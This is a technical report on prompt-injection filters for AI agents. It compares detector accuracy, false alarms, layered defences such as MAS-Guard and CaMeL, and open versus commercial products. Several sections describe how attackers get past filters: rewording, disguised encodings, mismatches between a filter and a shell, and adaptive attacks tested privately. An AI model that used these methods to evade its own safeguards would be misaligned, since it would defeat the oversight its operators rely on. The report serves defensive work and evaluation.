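All the text checks returned reasonable results, but the agent would still have emailed the invoice to a stranger. The fixed rule caught the problem because the address was new. If the attacker had used an address already in the user's contacts, the rule would have allowed the email and only the judge could have stopped it. The rule would also have interrupted a legitimate email if the user had never written to the accountant before.

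The harness can return the judge's reason to the agent, which may then propose an email to the accountant alone. The harness should run every check again on this new call. If the harness instead asks the user for approval, the request should show both addresses and the attachment's name, and explain where the second address came from.

The text checks also have to cover the attachment, because a scanner that reads only the message would miss a password or bank details in the PDF. If the PDF is a scanned image, the harness must first convert it to text. The harness should send the exact copy it checked, so that nothing can change the file after the check.

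## How the filters hold up against deliberate attack, and what layers add

Most of the detection rates so far come from fixed sets of attacks. A real attacker can study a filter and change an attack until it gets through. Operators often respond by making the filter stricter or by adding another one behind it. Either change can stop more attacks but tends to block more harmless work.

### Three ways past a filter

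Published bypasses fall mainly into three classes. The first is rewording, in which the attacker pursues the same aim without the phrases that a filter associates with attacks. The polite sentence in the plumber's email, for example, already reads like an ordinary request. Cleaning up the text doesn't help, because it is already plain.

Disguised encoding changes the characters but not the meaning. A capable language model can still read the text, but the text no longer matches the filter's rules or resembles the detector's training examples. Normalisation reverses the disguises its developers knew about, and a detector can learn to recognise those in its training data. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) reports that a detector built on DeBERTa caught 98.7% of 405 disguised attacks. The detector was trained on the same kinds of disguise, so the result is weak evidence of how well it would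 catch new ones.

In the third class, the filter reads a text differently from the program that acts on it. A command filter may interpret a command differently from the shell, or a detector may truncate a long email that the agent reads in full. The filter can then judge the text it examined correctly and still be wrong about what will happen. Adversa AI's GuardFall survey, from mid-2026, found that attackers could bypass the command filters in 10 of 11 open-source agents. The filter in Continue, a coding agent, withstood the attacks. Checking a command as the shell will interpret it narrows this gap, but no filter can stop an action that doesn't pass through it.

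In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to 12 published defences and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although attacks had almost never succeeded in most of the original evaluations. Liu's detection rates are likewise upper bounds, because attackers can adapt to the detectors. Anyone can download an open detector and test attacks against it in private, so an operator shouldn't count on the attacker having only one try, even though someone emailing a stranger's assistant may get few attempts and never learn which ones failed.

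### Harmless texts that look like attacks

Shire and Kim measured how often detectors flag harmless texts about security. They trained three detectors on 27,093 prompts, about half of them attacks. One detector counts words and word pairs, and the other two are encoders, DistilBERT and DeBERTa. On 3,918 new prompts from the same sources, all three had F1 scores above 0.96, averaged over five training runs with different random starting points.

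Shire and Kim then tried 1,472 harmless prompts about security, system prompts and related topics. They took 872 of these from three public collections of conversations and instructions, selecting them by topic, not by whether a detector had flagged them. The other 600 were newly written to resemble attacks. A second annotator, who couldn't see the first one's labels, agreed about whether a text was harmless in 199 of 200 sampled cases.

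| Detector | F1 on familiar data | Public texts flagged | Purpose-written texts flagged | Fewest public texts flagged with F1 of at least 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 0.966 | 46.2% | 33.2% | 24.1% |
| DistilBERT | 0.983 | 46.1% | 48.4% | 27.7% |
| DeBERTa | 0.988 | 31.4% | 48.1% | 22.6% |

The first three columns of figures use a threshold of 0.5. For the last column, Shire and Kim searched thresholds from 0 to 1 for one that kept F1 at 0.95 or higher while flagging at most 10% of the public texts. No threshold did this for any detector in any training run.

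In one training run, DeBERTa gave 32% of the harmless security texts a score of 0.9 or higher and 63% a score of 0.1 or lower, with few in between. A threshold high enough to let the high-scoring harmless texts through would also let through too many attacks. Recalibrating the scores to better estimate probability didn't help either, because it left the texts in the same order.

The word-counting model's weights show which words can cause these errors. Words such as "disregard", "guidelines" and "hidden" have high weights, and about 23% of the public texts contained terms associated with overriding instructions. The model scored a request for help with a system prompt that would resist hijacking at 0.85. The encoders may rely on similar clues, but Shire and Kim didn't test this directly. Phrasing also mattered, as DeBERTa flagged 59% of the public texts that were phrased like commands to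 a model, such as requests to play a role, compared with 25% of the others.

Retraining both encoders with 419 more harmless examples, in the style of the purpose-written texts, fixed only part of the problem. Shire and Kim found that DeBERTa's false-positive rate fell from 48.1% to 0.1% on the purpose-written texts, but only from 31.4% to 31.0% on the public texts. DistilBERT's rate on the public texts fell from 46.1% to 39.0%, which could be chance. Li and Liu used a similar remedy for PIGuard but tested it on other sentences written by GPT-4o-mini, so the benefit may be smaller on text from real users. Adding examples from public conversations might work better, but Shire and Kim haven't tried it.

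The training set may have made the problem worse. GPT-4o-mini had paraphrased all the harmless training examples, while many of the public test texts were users' original words. The detectors could have learned to associate paraphrased writing with harmless text, much as Fomin's classifiers learned to recognise datasets. This can't be the whole explanation, because DistilBERT flagged only 0.2% of harmless medical texts from another outside source.

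Shire and Kim also tested four detectors trained elsewhere. Three of them flagged fewer of the public texts but missed more attacks. ProtectAI v2 flagged 8.3% and had an F1 score of 0.904 on the main test. Prompt Guard 2 flagged 10.2% but caught only 37% of the attacks. The fourth, DeBERTa-PI, flagged 82.5% of the public texts, far more than any other detector. The public texts were chosen to be difficult, and on ordinary harmless prompts Shire and Kim's own DeBERTa detector flagged only 1.2%.

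### The cost of catching disguised attacks

A disguised attack hides some of the clues that a detector relies on, so it tends to get a lower score than a plain one. To catch it, the operator has to lower the threshold, but the detector then also flags harmless texts that contain only a few of the same clues.

In Shire and Kim's test, lowering ProtectAI v2's threshold from 0.5 to 0.002 raised the share of disguised attacks caught from 90.6% to 96.5%, but it also raised the share of harmless security texts flagged from 21.6% to 32.2%. The filter caught about 24 more attacks and produced about 156 more false alarms. The ratio would be worse in real traffic, where attacks are much rarer.

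Developers can instead train a detector on disguised text. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) describes a small Russian and English model trained this way to detect harmful requests as well as injections. The training data included both harmful and harmless examples in disguise, so that the model wouldn't learn to treat every disguise as an attack. The model still flagged 26.2% of harmless requests in one kind of disguise, compared with 1.6% in plain text. Across all the disguises in that test, it missed 13% of harmful requests and flagged 13% of harmless ones. YuFeng-XGuard-Reason-8B, a larger model, missed 21% and flagged 3%.

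Filters can also reduce the work an agent completes. *CT0* (2026) describes tests of three filters on the same 32 AgentDojo tasks, each with two fixed attacks. With no filter, 16 of 64 attacks succeeded, and the agent completed 23 of the 32 tasks when it wasn't under attack. One filter cut successful attacks to 4, but the agent completed only 13 tasks without attacks. Another cut successful attacks to 2 and left completed tasks at 22, which shows that a filter can block most of these attacks without losing that much work. The third, a set of fixed patterns, stopped every attack, but the agent completed its task in only 18 of the 64 runs with attacks, down from 42 with no filter.

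In *AutoDojo* (2026), PIGuard stopped every fixed attack on an agent running DeepSeek-v4-Pro, but newly generated attacks still succeeded 8.2% of the time. PIGuard also reduced the share of tasks the agent completed from 89.5% to 54.4%.

### The arithmetic of a second filter

Suppose two filters each miss 20% of attacks, and an attack succeeds only if it gets past both. If their errors are independent, the second filter misses 20% of the attacks that the first one missed, so together they miss 0.20 × 0.20, or 4%. If both miss exactly the same attacks, the combined miss rate stays at 20%.

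For two filters with the same miss rate m, the combined miss rate is:

m² + r × m × (1 − m)

Here r is the correlation between their misses, which is 0 when the misses are independent and 1 when they are identical. If r is 0.5, the two filters together would miss 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16, or 12% of attacks. That is three times the 4% obtained by multiplying the two miss rates.

Two detectors trained on the same public datasets probably miss many of the same attacks. A detector and a rule about email recipients have fewer misses in common, because the rule checks the address and ignores the wording of the plumber's email. An attacker who knows about both filters can look for an attack that gets past both, so even if their misses are only weakly correlated on a benchmark, that may not last. Repeated attempts also help the attacker. If each of 20 different attacks has an independent 4% chance of success,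 the chance that at least one succeeds is 56%.

Adding a second filter also increases false alarms. If two filters each flag 1% of harmless tool outputs and their errors are independent, at least one of them flags 1.99%. For an agent that reads 20 outputs per task, the share of harmless tasks with at least one false alarm rises from 18% to 33%. If the filters make the same mistakes, the second adds fewer false alarms but also catches few extra attacks.

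An operator could require both filters to agree before blocking an output. If the filters' errors are independent, that would cut false alarms to 0.01% of outputs, but an attack would need to get past only one filter, and 36% of attacks would succeed. It may be better to let one filter block clear cases and use the other to trigger an approval request before actions that are hard to undo.

### LlamaFirewall's combined test

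LlamaFirewall was an early open toolkit with layers that examine different things. In 2025, Chennabasappa and colleagues tested its input detector, Prompt Guard 2, together with its judge, AlignmentCheck, on the AgentDojo benchmark. They reported that attack success fell from 17.6% to 1.75%.

*LlamaFirewall and Codex CLI* (2026), a later summary, reports that Prompt Guard 2 alone reduced the attack success rate to 7.5% with little loss of completed tasks. Adding AlignmentCheck therefore stopped about three-quarters of the attacks that still succeeded against Prompt Guard 2 alone. But with both filters, the agent completed 42.7% of its tasks instead of 47.7%, a relative drop of about one-tenth.

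These results are now mainly of historical interest. The tests used a fixed set of attacks against agents running older models, and a recent test of the same toolkit found a much smaller benefit.

### MAS-Guard

That test comes from *MAS-Guard* (Kachuee, Htut and colleagues, 2026), a paper by a group at Oracle. The paper describes a system with three layers. In the first, a judge checks each agent locally for direct injections in the user's messages, planted instructions in tool outputs, and actions the user didn't intend. It skips tool calls that the developer has marked as read-only. The second layer is a set of fixed rules about which agents may communicate, in what format and with what capabilities. In the third, a judge compares messages between agents with a written description of each agent's role.

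Kachuee and colleagues tested MAS-Guard on six benchmarks with 6,615 attack cases and 1,850 harmless ones. It reduced the overall attack success rate from 27.1% to 4.8% with GPT-5.6-Terra, from 30.6% to 4.2% with Muse-Glimmer-30B, and from 30.9% to 8.8% with Grok-4.3. The average score on harmless tasks fell by 1.6, 0.5 and 0.6 percentage points respectively.

The table shows what each layer contributed in the same test with GPT-5.6-Terra, measured by attack success overall and on three of the benchmarks. In ACIArena, attackers try to mislead a group of agents. AgentLeak measures leaks of private data, and ASB measures whether an agent runs a malicious tool.

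| Layers in use | Overall | ACIArena | AgentLeak | ASB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.1% | 24.0% | 23.1% | 44.6% |
| Fixed rules | 26.4% | 22.3% | 22.8% | 44.7% |
| Role judge | 21.7% | 12.0% | 5.7% | 36.6% |
| Local checks | 7.8% | 23.8% | 10.2% | 15.0% |
| Local checks and role judge | 5.1% | 12.0% | 4.4% | 14.2% |
| All three | 4.8% | 11.0% | 5.0% | 13.2% |

These figures give a rough test of whether the two layers fail independently. Local checks alone let through 29% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded (7.8 out of 27.1), and the role judge alone let through 80%. If the two had failed independently, attack success with both would have been about 6.2%. The measured rate was slightly lower, at 5.1%.

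The layers did well together mainly because they were effective on different benchmarks. On ACIArena, the role judge halved attack success and local checks made almost no difference, while on ASB local checks accounted for most of the reduction. Within a single benchmark, the second layer sometimes helped less than it would have if the layers failed independently. On AgentLeak, independent failures would have left attack success at 2.5%, but it was 4.4%. That gap is about as large as the margin of error, so it is only weak evidence that the layers tend to miss the same attacks.

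The fixed rules added little because most attacks used permitted routes and valid formats. They are still useful for requirements that should hold whatever a message contains, such as a ban on one agent contacting another.

The overall figures depend heavily on one benchmark, OverThink, which accounts for 35% of the attack cases. Its attacks only try to make a model waste tokens on unnecessary reasoning. MAS-Guard reduced their success rate from 34.5% to zero, but just marking untrusted text as data reduced it to 0.7%. Without OverThink, MAS-Guard would have reduced the overall attack success rate with GPT-5.6-Terra from about 23% to 7%.

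The test also favoured MAS-Guard in other ways. A coding agent wrote MAS-Guard's policies using each benchmark's documentation and sample cases, and for AgentLeak the policy listed which data each task was allowed to use. An operator would have to write equally precise rules for real work. When MAS-Guard asked for a person's approval, the test counted the answer as no, but a real user might approve a harmful action. The attacks came from existing benchmarks, so the results don't show how MAS-Guard would perform against an attacker who had studied it.

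In the same comparison, with GPT-5.6-Terra, LlamaFirewall reduced the overall attack success rate only from 27.1% to 22.1%. It did better on ASB, where the rate fell from 44.6% to 19.6%, but had no effect on OverThink. With Grok-4.3, it reduced the overall rate from 30.9% to 17.1%. Kachuee and colleagues ran AlignmentCheck with Llama 4 Scout, a smaller model than the Maverick model Meta had used, so this wasn't an exact repeat of Meta's test. These results are still a good reason not to expect a 90% reduction from LlamaFirewall on a new agent.

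### Delay

When filters run one after another, their delays add up. If they run in parallel, as MAS-Guard's local checks do, the agent waits only for the slowest filter.

A filter's published delay may not apply to another installation. Oblakov and colleagues measured a median of 14.3 milliseconds for HiveTraceGuard-Pro in one serving setup and 32.75 milliseconds in another, using the same model weights. For an agent that reads 20 tool outputs in turn, the filter would add about 0.3 seconds per task in the first setup and 0.7 seconds in the second.

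Model size is also an unreliable guide to speed. In the faster run, a guard with 1 billion parameters took 20.5 milliseconds, while one with 0.6 billion took 37.2. The slowest guard, with 8 billion parameters, took 243 milliseconds, which would add almost five seconds over 20 outputs. These tests sent one request at a time, so a busy server could be slower. Operators should measure the delay on their own hardware, with as many simultaneous requests as they expect.

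Slow checks can also weaken security. Kachuee and colleagues gave MAS-Guard's system layer 45 seconds to process each event. If the checks take longer, the system cancels them, records the timeout and lets the event through. An operator who adds slow layers to such a system should therefore watch for timeouts.

### Limiting harm without recognising the attack

Even with more filters, the agent still depends on at least one of them recognising the attack. CaMeL, a 2025 design from Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, avoids this by preventing untrusted text from choosing the agent's actions. One model reads only the user's request and writes a short program of the steps to take. A second model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted text and extracts the values the program needs. The software that runs the program tracks where each value came from and checks it against a policy before using it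 in a tool call.

For the invoice task, the program would search the user's email, extract the due date and create a calendar entry. The planted sentence can't add a step that sends an email, however the attacker words it. It might still cause the second model to extract the wrong date, because CaMeL controls what the agent does with a value but doesn't check whether the value is correct.

This protection makes the agent less flexible. If the user asks it to do whatever the plumber's email requests, the first model can't plan the steps, because they depend on what the email contains. Someone also has to write the policies, and the second model adds cost and delay.

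Kachuee and colleagues tested a related design called FIDES, which stores untrusted text separately and gives the planning model only a reference to it. A model without tools can process the hidden text when necessary. With GPT-5.6-Terra, FIDES reduced attack success on AgentLeak from 23.1% to zero and on ACIArena from 24.0% to 1.2%. Both rates were lower than with MAS-Guard. But the overall score on harmless tasks fell from 50.0% to 43.3%, and with Grok-4.3 from 59.0% to 47.9%. The loss was largest when the agent had to answer questions from retrieved documents, where GPT-5.6-Terra's accuracy fell from 81.3% to 49.1%.

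FIDES also reduced attack success on ASB only slightly, from 44.6% to 39.3%. In one of these cases, the malicious instruction was part of the user's message, which FIDES doesn't hide from the planning model. This could happen in practice if a user pastes text from a website into a request. Operators using such a design may therefore still want a detector on user messages and a check on actions that are hard to undo.

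## Comparing open and commercial filters

Developers can assemble most of these filters from open-source parts, but many companies buy one instead. A commercial filter is usually a hosted service that receives text from the harness over the internet and returns a verdict. The vendor maintains the filter but rarely publishes the model behind it. Operators can run an open filter on their own machines and inspect or change it, but they have to maintain it themselves.

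*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 33 systems from 17 developers on detection, false positives, delay and cost. Some are specialised filters, both open and commercial, and the others are general language models used as judges, all with the same prompt. None of the three researchers works for a company that sells filters.

### Harmful content

The first test used 300 harmless requests and 1,100 harmful ones, in categories such as fraud, cyberattacks and self-harm. Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, an open-weight filter from Alibaba, detected 94.9% of the harmful requests, the highest rate in the test, and flagged none of the harmless ones. Because there were only 300 harmless requests, the filter's true false-positive rate could still be as high as 1.3%. Two general open-weight models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Mistral's Ministral 3B, weren't significantly worse.

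The specialised commercial filters did less well. Lakera Guard caught 89.6% of the harmful requests but also flagged 20.3% of the harmless ones. OpenAI's free moderation service caught 74.1%. Microsoft's Azure text analysis caught 52.9% in a single run, mainly because its coverage is narrow. It caught at least 90% of hate speech, sexual content and self-harm, but only 7% of requests about cyberattacks. Some open filters also did badly. Meta's Llama Guard 4 caught 70.4%, and Google's small ShieldGemma caught 18.3%.

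In an early run, Ministral 3B came first with about 97%. An uncensored Mistral model had written some of the harmful requests, so Waibl and colleagues suspected that Ministral was detecting the style of a related model. They had another model paraphrase those requests, and Ministral's score fell to 94% while the other scores barely changed.

A buyer worried about planted instructions can learn little from this test, because their wording is often harmless.

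### Jailbreaks

Lakera Guard caught 95.3% of jailbreaks, more than any other system, but it also flagged 81.9% of harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak. An example would be a request for cooking advice inside an elaborate role-play. Waibl and colleagues labelled these requests harmless because they wanted to test whether a filter detects harmful intent.

A vendor could reasonably object to that label. Someone who disguises a request for a recipe may well be testing the filter, and most applications would lose little by blocking such requests. The 81.9% is an average over three collections, and in one, all 836 harmless prompts are versions of a single sentence. Lakera flagged 95.9% of those, but only 53.6% of the harmless prompts in the researchers' main collection.

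This defence doesn't apply to the first test, where Lakera flagged a fifth of the ordinary requests even though nothing was disguised. The researchers used Lakera's free tier with the default policy, so a paying customer might get better results by adjusting the settings.

On jailbreaks, general models offered a better balance between detection and false positives. GPT-5.2 caught 90.5% and flagged 15.9% of harmless requests, while gpt-oss-120b caught 88.2% and flagged 14.7%. PIGuard, the best open detector in this test, caught 72.7% and flagged 58.5%. The general models were slower, averaging 1.25 seconds for GPT-5.2 and 2.46 for gpt-oss-120b, compared with 0.21 for both Lakera and PIGuard. For detecting jailbreaks, the choice between a specialised detector and a general model matters more than the choice between open and commercial.

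### Prompt injection

Waibl and colleagues used two public collections of injections, one from the company deepset and one called Prompt Injection Malignant. The table gives results, as percentages, for six of the 19 systems they tested.

| System | deepset attacks caught | deepset harmless prompts flagged | Malignant attacks caught | Malignant harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lakera Guard | 91.6 | 16.0 | 99.5 | 12.8 |
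| PIGuard | 85.2 | 0.0 | 99.0 | 0.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 44.5 | 3.6 | 93.9 | 1.7 |
| LLM Guard | 40.3 | 0.8 | 85.4 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 36.5 | 3.5 | 96.0 | 1.2 |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 22.8 | 0.3 | 93.5 | 0.2 |

On average across the two collections, Lakera caught 95.6% of attacks with 14.4% false positives, and PIGuard caught 92.1% with 0.3%. In total, Lakera caught about 18 more attacks than PIGuard and raised about 230 more false alarms. Most operators would prefer PIGuard on these figures. But each system ran at a single setting, and Lakera might have matched PIGuard's false-positive rate at a setting that flags fewer prompts, without missing many more attacks.

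The general models are at a disadvantage here because they were prompted to judge whether a text was harmful, not whether it was an injection, and many of the deepset injections contain fairly innocent requests. deepset also included translations. Prompts that combine a legitimate request with an injection had fooled its first detectors, so it included those too.

### PIGuard had trained on most of the deepset collection

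PIGuard's lead over the other open detectors comes almost entirely from the deepset collection, since most systems did well on Malignant. Li and Liu list 546 prompts from deepset's collection in PIGuard's training data, 203 of them attacks and 343 harmless. HiddenLayer's *Evaluating Prompt Injection Datasets* counts 662 prompts in the whole collection and recommends using it with caution. Waibl and colleagues tested on all 662, so PIGuard had already trained on about 82% of them.

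PIGuard caught about 224 of the 263 deepset attacks, but it had trained on 203 of them. If it caught all 203, it caught only about 21 of the 60 new ones, or 35%. That is the worst case, and PIGuard may have done much better on the new attacks. A fair test would use only those 60 attacks and the 56 harmless prompts that PIGuard hadn't trained on.

Buyers could make the same mistake in their own tests. Lakera's *Evaluation Datasets* suggests public collections for customers to test its product. Two of these, with 79 and 104 jailbreak prompts, appear in full in PIGuard's training data. Using them to compare the two products would give PIGuard an unfair advantage. Lakera may also have trained on public collections, but outsiders can't check whether it did.

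An older comparison shows how much the choice of test matters. In 2024, Li and Liu tested the version of Lakera Guard then available on Lakera's own benchmark, PINT, where it caught 96% of injections and PIGuard caught 86%. On attacks from one half of BIPIA, PIGuard caught 68% and Lakera Guard 12%. PIGuard's training data included the other half, so each filter did better on familiar material. Both passed about 87% of the harmless sentences containing words common in attacks.

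None of these tests used an agent's tool outputs. In Liu's test, PIGuard caught only 2.1% of AgentDojo's attacks. That test left out commercial services, so Lakera might do much better or have the same weakness. Lakera was also the only commercial injection detector in BELLS-O, so its results can't show whether commercial detectors are better in general.

### What happens when a security company buys a filter

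Buyers also have to consider whether anyone will still maintain a filter in two years. The Agent Security Index, a product directory, listed 102 tools in November 2026 and marked 28 as acquired or owned by a parent company. Lakera Guard is now Check Point AI Guardrails, according to Lakera's documentation. Prompt Security belongs to SentinelOne, and CalypsoAI's product is now F5 AI Guardrails.

An acquisition can set back an open project, as happened with LLM Guard. The security company Palo Alto Networks acquired its developer, Protect AI. Development slowed, and in July 2026 the project's code became read-only, according to Grepture, which sells a competing product. Cankurt, in *LLM Guard*, dates the last release to May 2025 and notes that the project's detection models are no longer maintained either. These models include ProtectAI v2, which already did badly in tests on agent traffic.

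LLM Guard's licence still lets anyone use and change the code. PyPI's *llm guardrails maintained* describes a copy whose maintainers promise to fix security flaws quickly. Customers of a closed service can't switch to a copy like this if the vendor withdraws the service. But an open licence doesn't oblige anyone to maintain the code, so an operator should check who maintains a copy before relying on it.

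Open projects can also decline without being acquired. Vigil, an open injection scanner, last received new code in January 2024, according to the Agent Security Index. The tracking site beam's *Is guardrails-ai/guardrails still actively maintained?* (2026) rated Guardrails AI as "stalling" in October, with its last change in August. A few weeks without changes are weak evidence of decline, but they are a reason to check again before adopting the project. Projects from large companies, such as NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails and Microsoft's open-source Agent Governance Toolkit, are less likely to be sold, though their owners can still lose interest.

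### Cloud filters and free tools

The large cloud providers sell filters alongside their models. The Agent Security Index describes these services:

| Service | What it checks | Limits and options |
|---|---|---|
| Azure Prompt Shields | Attacks in user prompts and in documents | Scanning of agents' tool responses is in preview and covers only some tools |
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | Prompt attacks, personal data, banned topics and unsupported claims | Also works with models outside Bedrock |
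| Google Cloud Model Armor | Injections, jailbreaks, sensitive data and malicious links | Works with any model |
| Cloudflare AI Security for Apps | Injections, personal data and unsafe topics | Detection is a paid addition for enterprise customers |

For an email assistant, the limit on Azure's service matters most, and the operator should check whether the service scans email search results.

Some products mix open and commercial parts. Cloudflare has used Meta's open-weight Llama Guard 3 in its commercial service. Palo Alto Networks' *Securing GenAI with AI Runtime Security and NVIDIA NeMo Guardrails* describes how developers can call the company's paid filter from NVIDIA's open toolkit. Some commercial products can also run without sending text to an outside service. Fortinet, for example, sells a gateway that customers run themselves.

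A free product may still be closed. OpenAI's moderation model is free to use, but nobody outside the company can download it. In October 2026 the antivirus company Bitdefender released AI Guardian, a free Mac program that checks an agent's actions before they happen. According to *The agent itself has become its own entity to secure* (Udinmwen, 2026), it blocks prompt injection, tampered MCP tools and unauthorised access to credentials. It could suit someone who runs a coding agent on a laptop and would never set up a gateway, but BELLS-O didn't include it. Users should find out what any such program sends to its maker before installing it, because it may read everything the agent reads.

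### The case for an open filter

The operator of an open filter can keep all the text on its own machines. A hosted filter that checks every tool output of an email assistant receives every email the assistant reads, including any that contain passwords. A local secret scanner can redact credentials before the emails are sent to the hosted filter, but it can't remove everything private from them.

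An open detector is also easier to audit. Li and Liu published PIGuard's training data, so anyone could discover its overlap with the deepset collection. Many makers of open-weight detectors don't publish their training data, so a buyer who wants to check for such overlap would need to ask for the data as well as the model.

Operators can retrain an open model on their own traffic, which customers of a closed service usually can't do. This may be the strongest argument for choosing an open model. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) tested PIGuard on attacks against agents, including planted instructions that stay dormant until a later event triggers them. PIGuard caught 47% of the dormant instructions and 24% of the immediate ones. After training on about 32,000 examples from the same source, it caught about 94% of each. Its overall F1 score rose from 0.52 to 0.94, and its false-positive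 rate rose from about 1% to 5%. A detector trained this way may do worse on attacks from a new source.

An operator can also keep using the same version of an open model. xAI withdrew Grok 4.1 Fast before Waibl and colleagues could repeat their tests on it. Lakera's detection rate for harmful outputs was 7.8 points higher than in a run six months earlier. The vendor may have improved the product, but the scores of two downloaded models changed even more, so changes in the test setup may explain part of the increase.

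Open licences differ in what they allow. PIGuard has the permissive MIT licence, according to leolee99's download page for the model, *PIGuard*. Detectors built on Meta's Prompt Guard 2 come under the Llama Community License. Johnnyagah's page for one such detector, *Prompt Injection Guardrail*, tells users to review Meta's terms before redistributing it or using it commercially.

### The case for a commercial filter

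A commercial vendor runs the servers, watches for new attacks and updates the detector, which many operators would otherwise neglect to do. An operator who installs an open detector and never tests it again may be less protected than one who uses a mediocre service run by a competent team. Vendors can also learn from attacks on many customers, while a single company may receive too few attacks to train a detector on.

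Commercial products often cover more of the agent's loop than a single detector does. According to the Agent Security Index, Check Point's service screens prompts, outputs, tool calls, tool responses and tool descriptions. F5 lists ready-made rules for privacy regulations and logs designed for auditors. A company could build all this from open-source components, but it would have to connect them and keep them compatible.

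Secrecy also gives a commercial filter some protection. Attackers can't test a hosted service in private as they can an open detector, and the vendor can limit or investigate repeated attempts. However, an attacker may be able to open an account with the same vendor and test attacks through it.

Support is worth paying for if the contract is specific. A buyer should ask how quickly the vendor responds to a failure, how long it keeps the text it screens, whether it trains on that text, and whether it gives notice before changing the model. The contract should also let the buyer test the service with published attacks.

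### A small team with private data

Suppose an accounting practice with five staff uses an email assistant to read clients' invoices. The assistant reads about 10,000 tool outputs a month. The company that hosts the assistant's language model already receives the emails, and a separate commercial filter would send them to a second company.

The practice should start with a small detector on its own computer. Prompt Guard 2 (22M) is a reasonable candidate because it needs little computing power and raised no false alarms in Liu's agent tests. But it missed about 40% of the attacks even when set to allow 1% false positives, so the practice should also add a rule that the assistant may email only addresses in the client file.

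Renting a large GPU for this would be wasteful. Waibl and colleagues paid $2.39 an hour for an Nvidia H100. At that rate, running one all month would cost about $1,745, or 17 cents per tool output. The practice's main expense will be paying for someone's time to install updates and repeat the tests.

If nobody can do that work, a cloud filter may be safer than a neglected local one. The best choice would be a filter from the company that already hosts the model or the email, since no new company would receive the text. The practice should still check where that company processes the text and how long it keeps it.

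### A company with heavy traffic

Now suppose a retailer's customer-service agents read 50 million tool outputs a month. The costs that Waibl and colleagues measured on jailbreak and injection prompts would give these monthly totals:

| Filter | Cost per 1,000 prompts | Cost for 50 million |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 as a judge | $1.049 | $52,450 |
| gpt-oss-120b as a judge, on a hosted service | $0.136 | $6,800 |
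| PIGuard on a rented H100, one prompt at a time | $0.066 | $3,300 |

Long tool outputs would cost more than these prompts did. The PIGuard figure also applies only if the GPUs are never idle, and it excludes the cost of the engineers who maintain them. Processing prompts in batches can make a local model much cheaper. For Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, batching cut the cost per 1,000 harmful-content checks from about 13 cents to less than half a cent, though part of the saving came from a cheaper GPU. Each prompt must wait for its batch, however, which may be too slow when a customer is waiting for a reply.

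False alarms may cost the retailer more than computing does. Each percentage point in the false-positive rate adds about 500,000 wrongly flagged outputs a month, too many for people to review. The retailer should compare open and commercial detectors on its own traffic, with both set to the same false-positive rate. It can ask vendors for a trial and a price based on that traffic.

Unlike the accounting practice, the retailer has enough data to retrain an open detector. If the retrained detector does about as well as the best commercial one, the retailer can run it on every tool output and pay for a second check by the commercial one only on risky actions, such as large refunds. If the commercial detector misses far fewer attacks, it may be worth using on everything, provided the contract protects customers' data.

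In either case, the retailer should connect its filters through a gateway so that it can replace one without changing every agent. LiteLLM's *Team Bring-Your-Own Guardrails* lists connections to open filters such as Microsoft's Presidio and commercial ones such as Palo Alto Networks' filter. The retailer could run a new filter in shadow mode alongside the old one and switch only after comparing their decisions on the same traffic.
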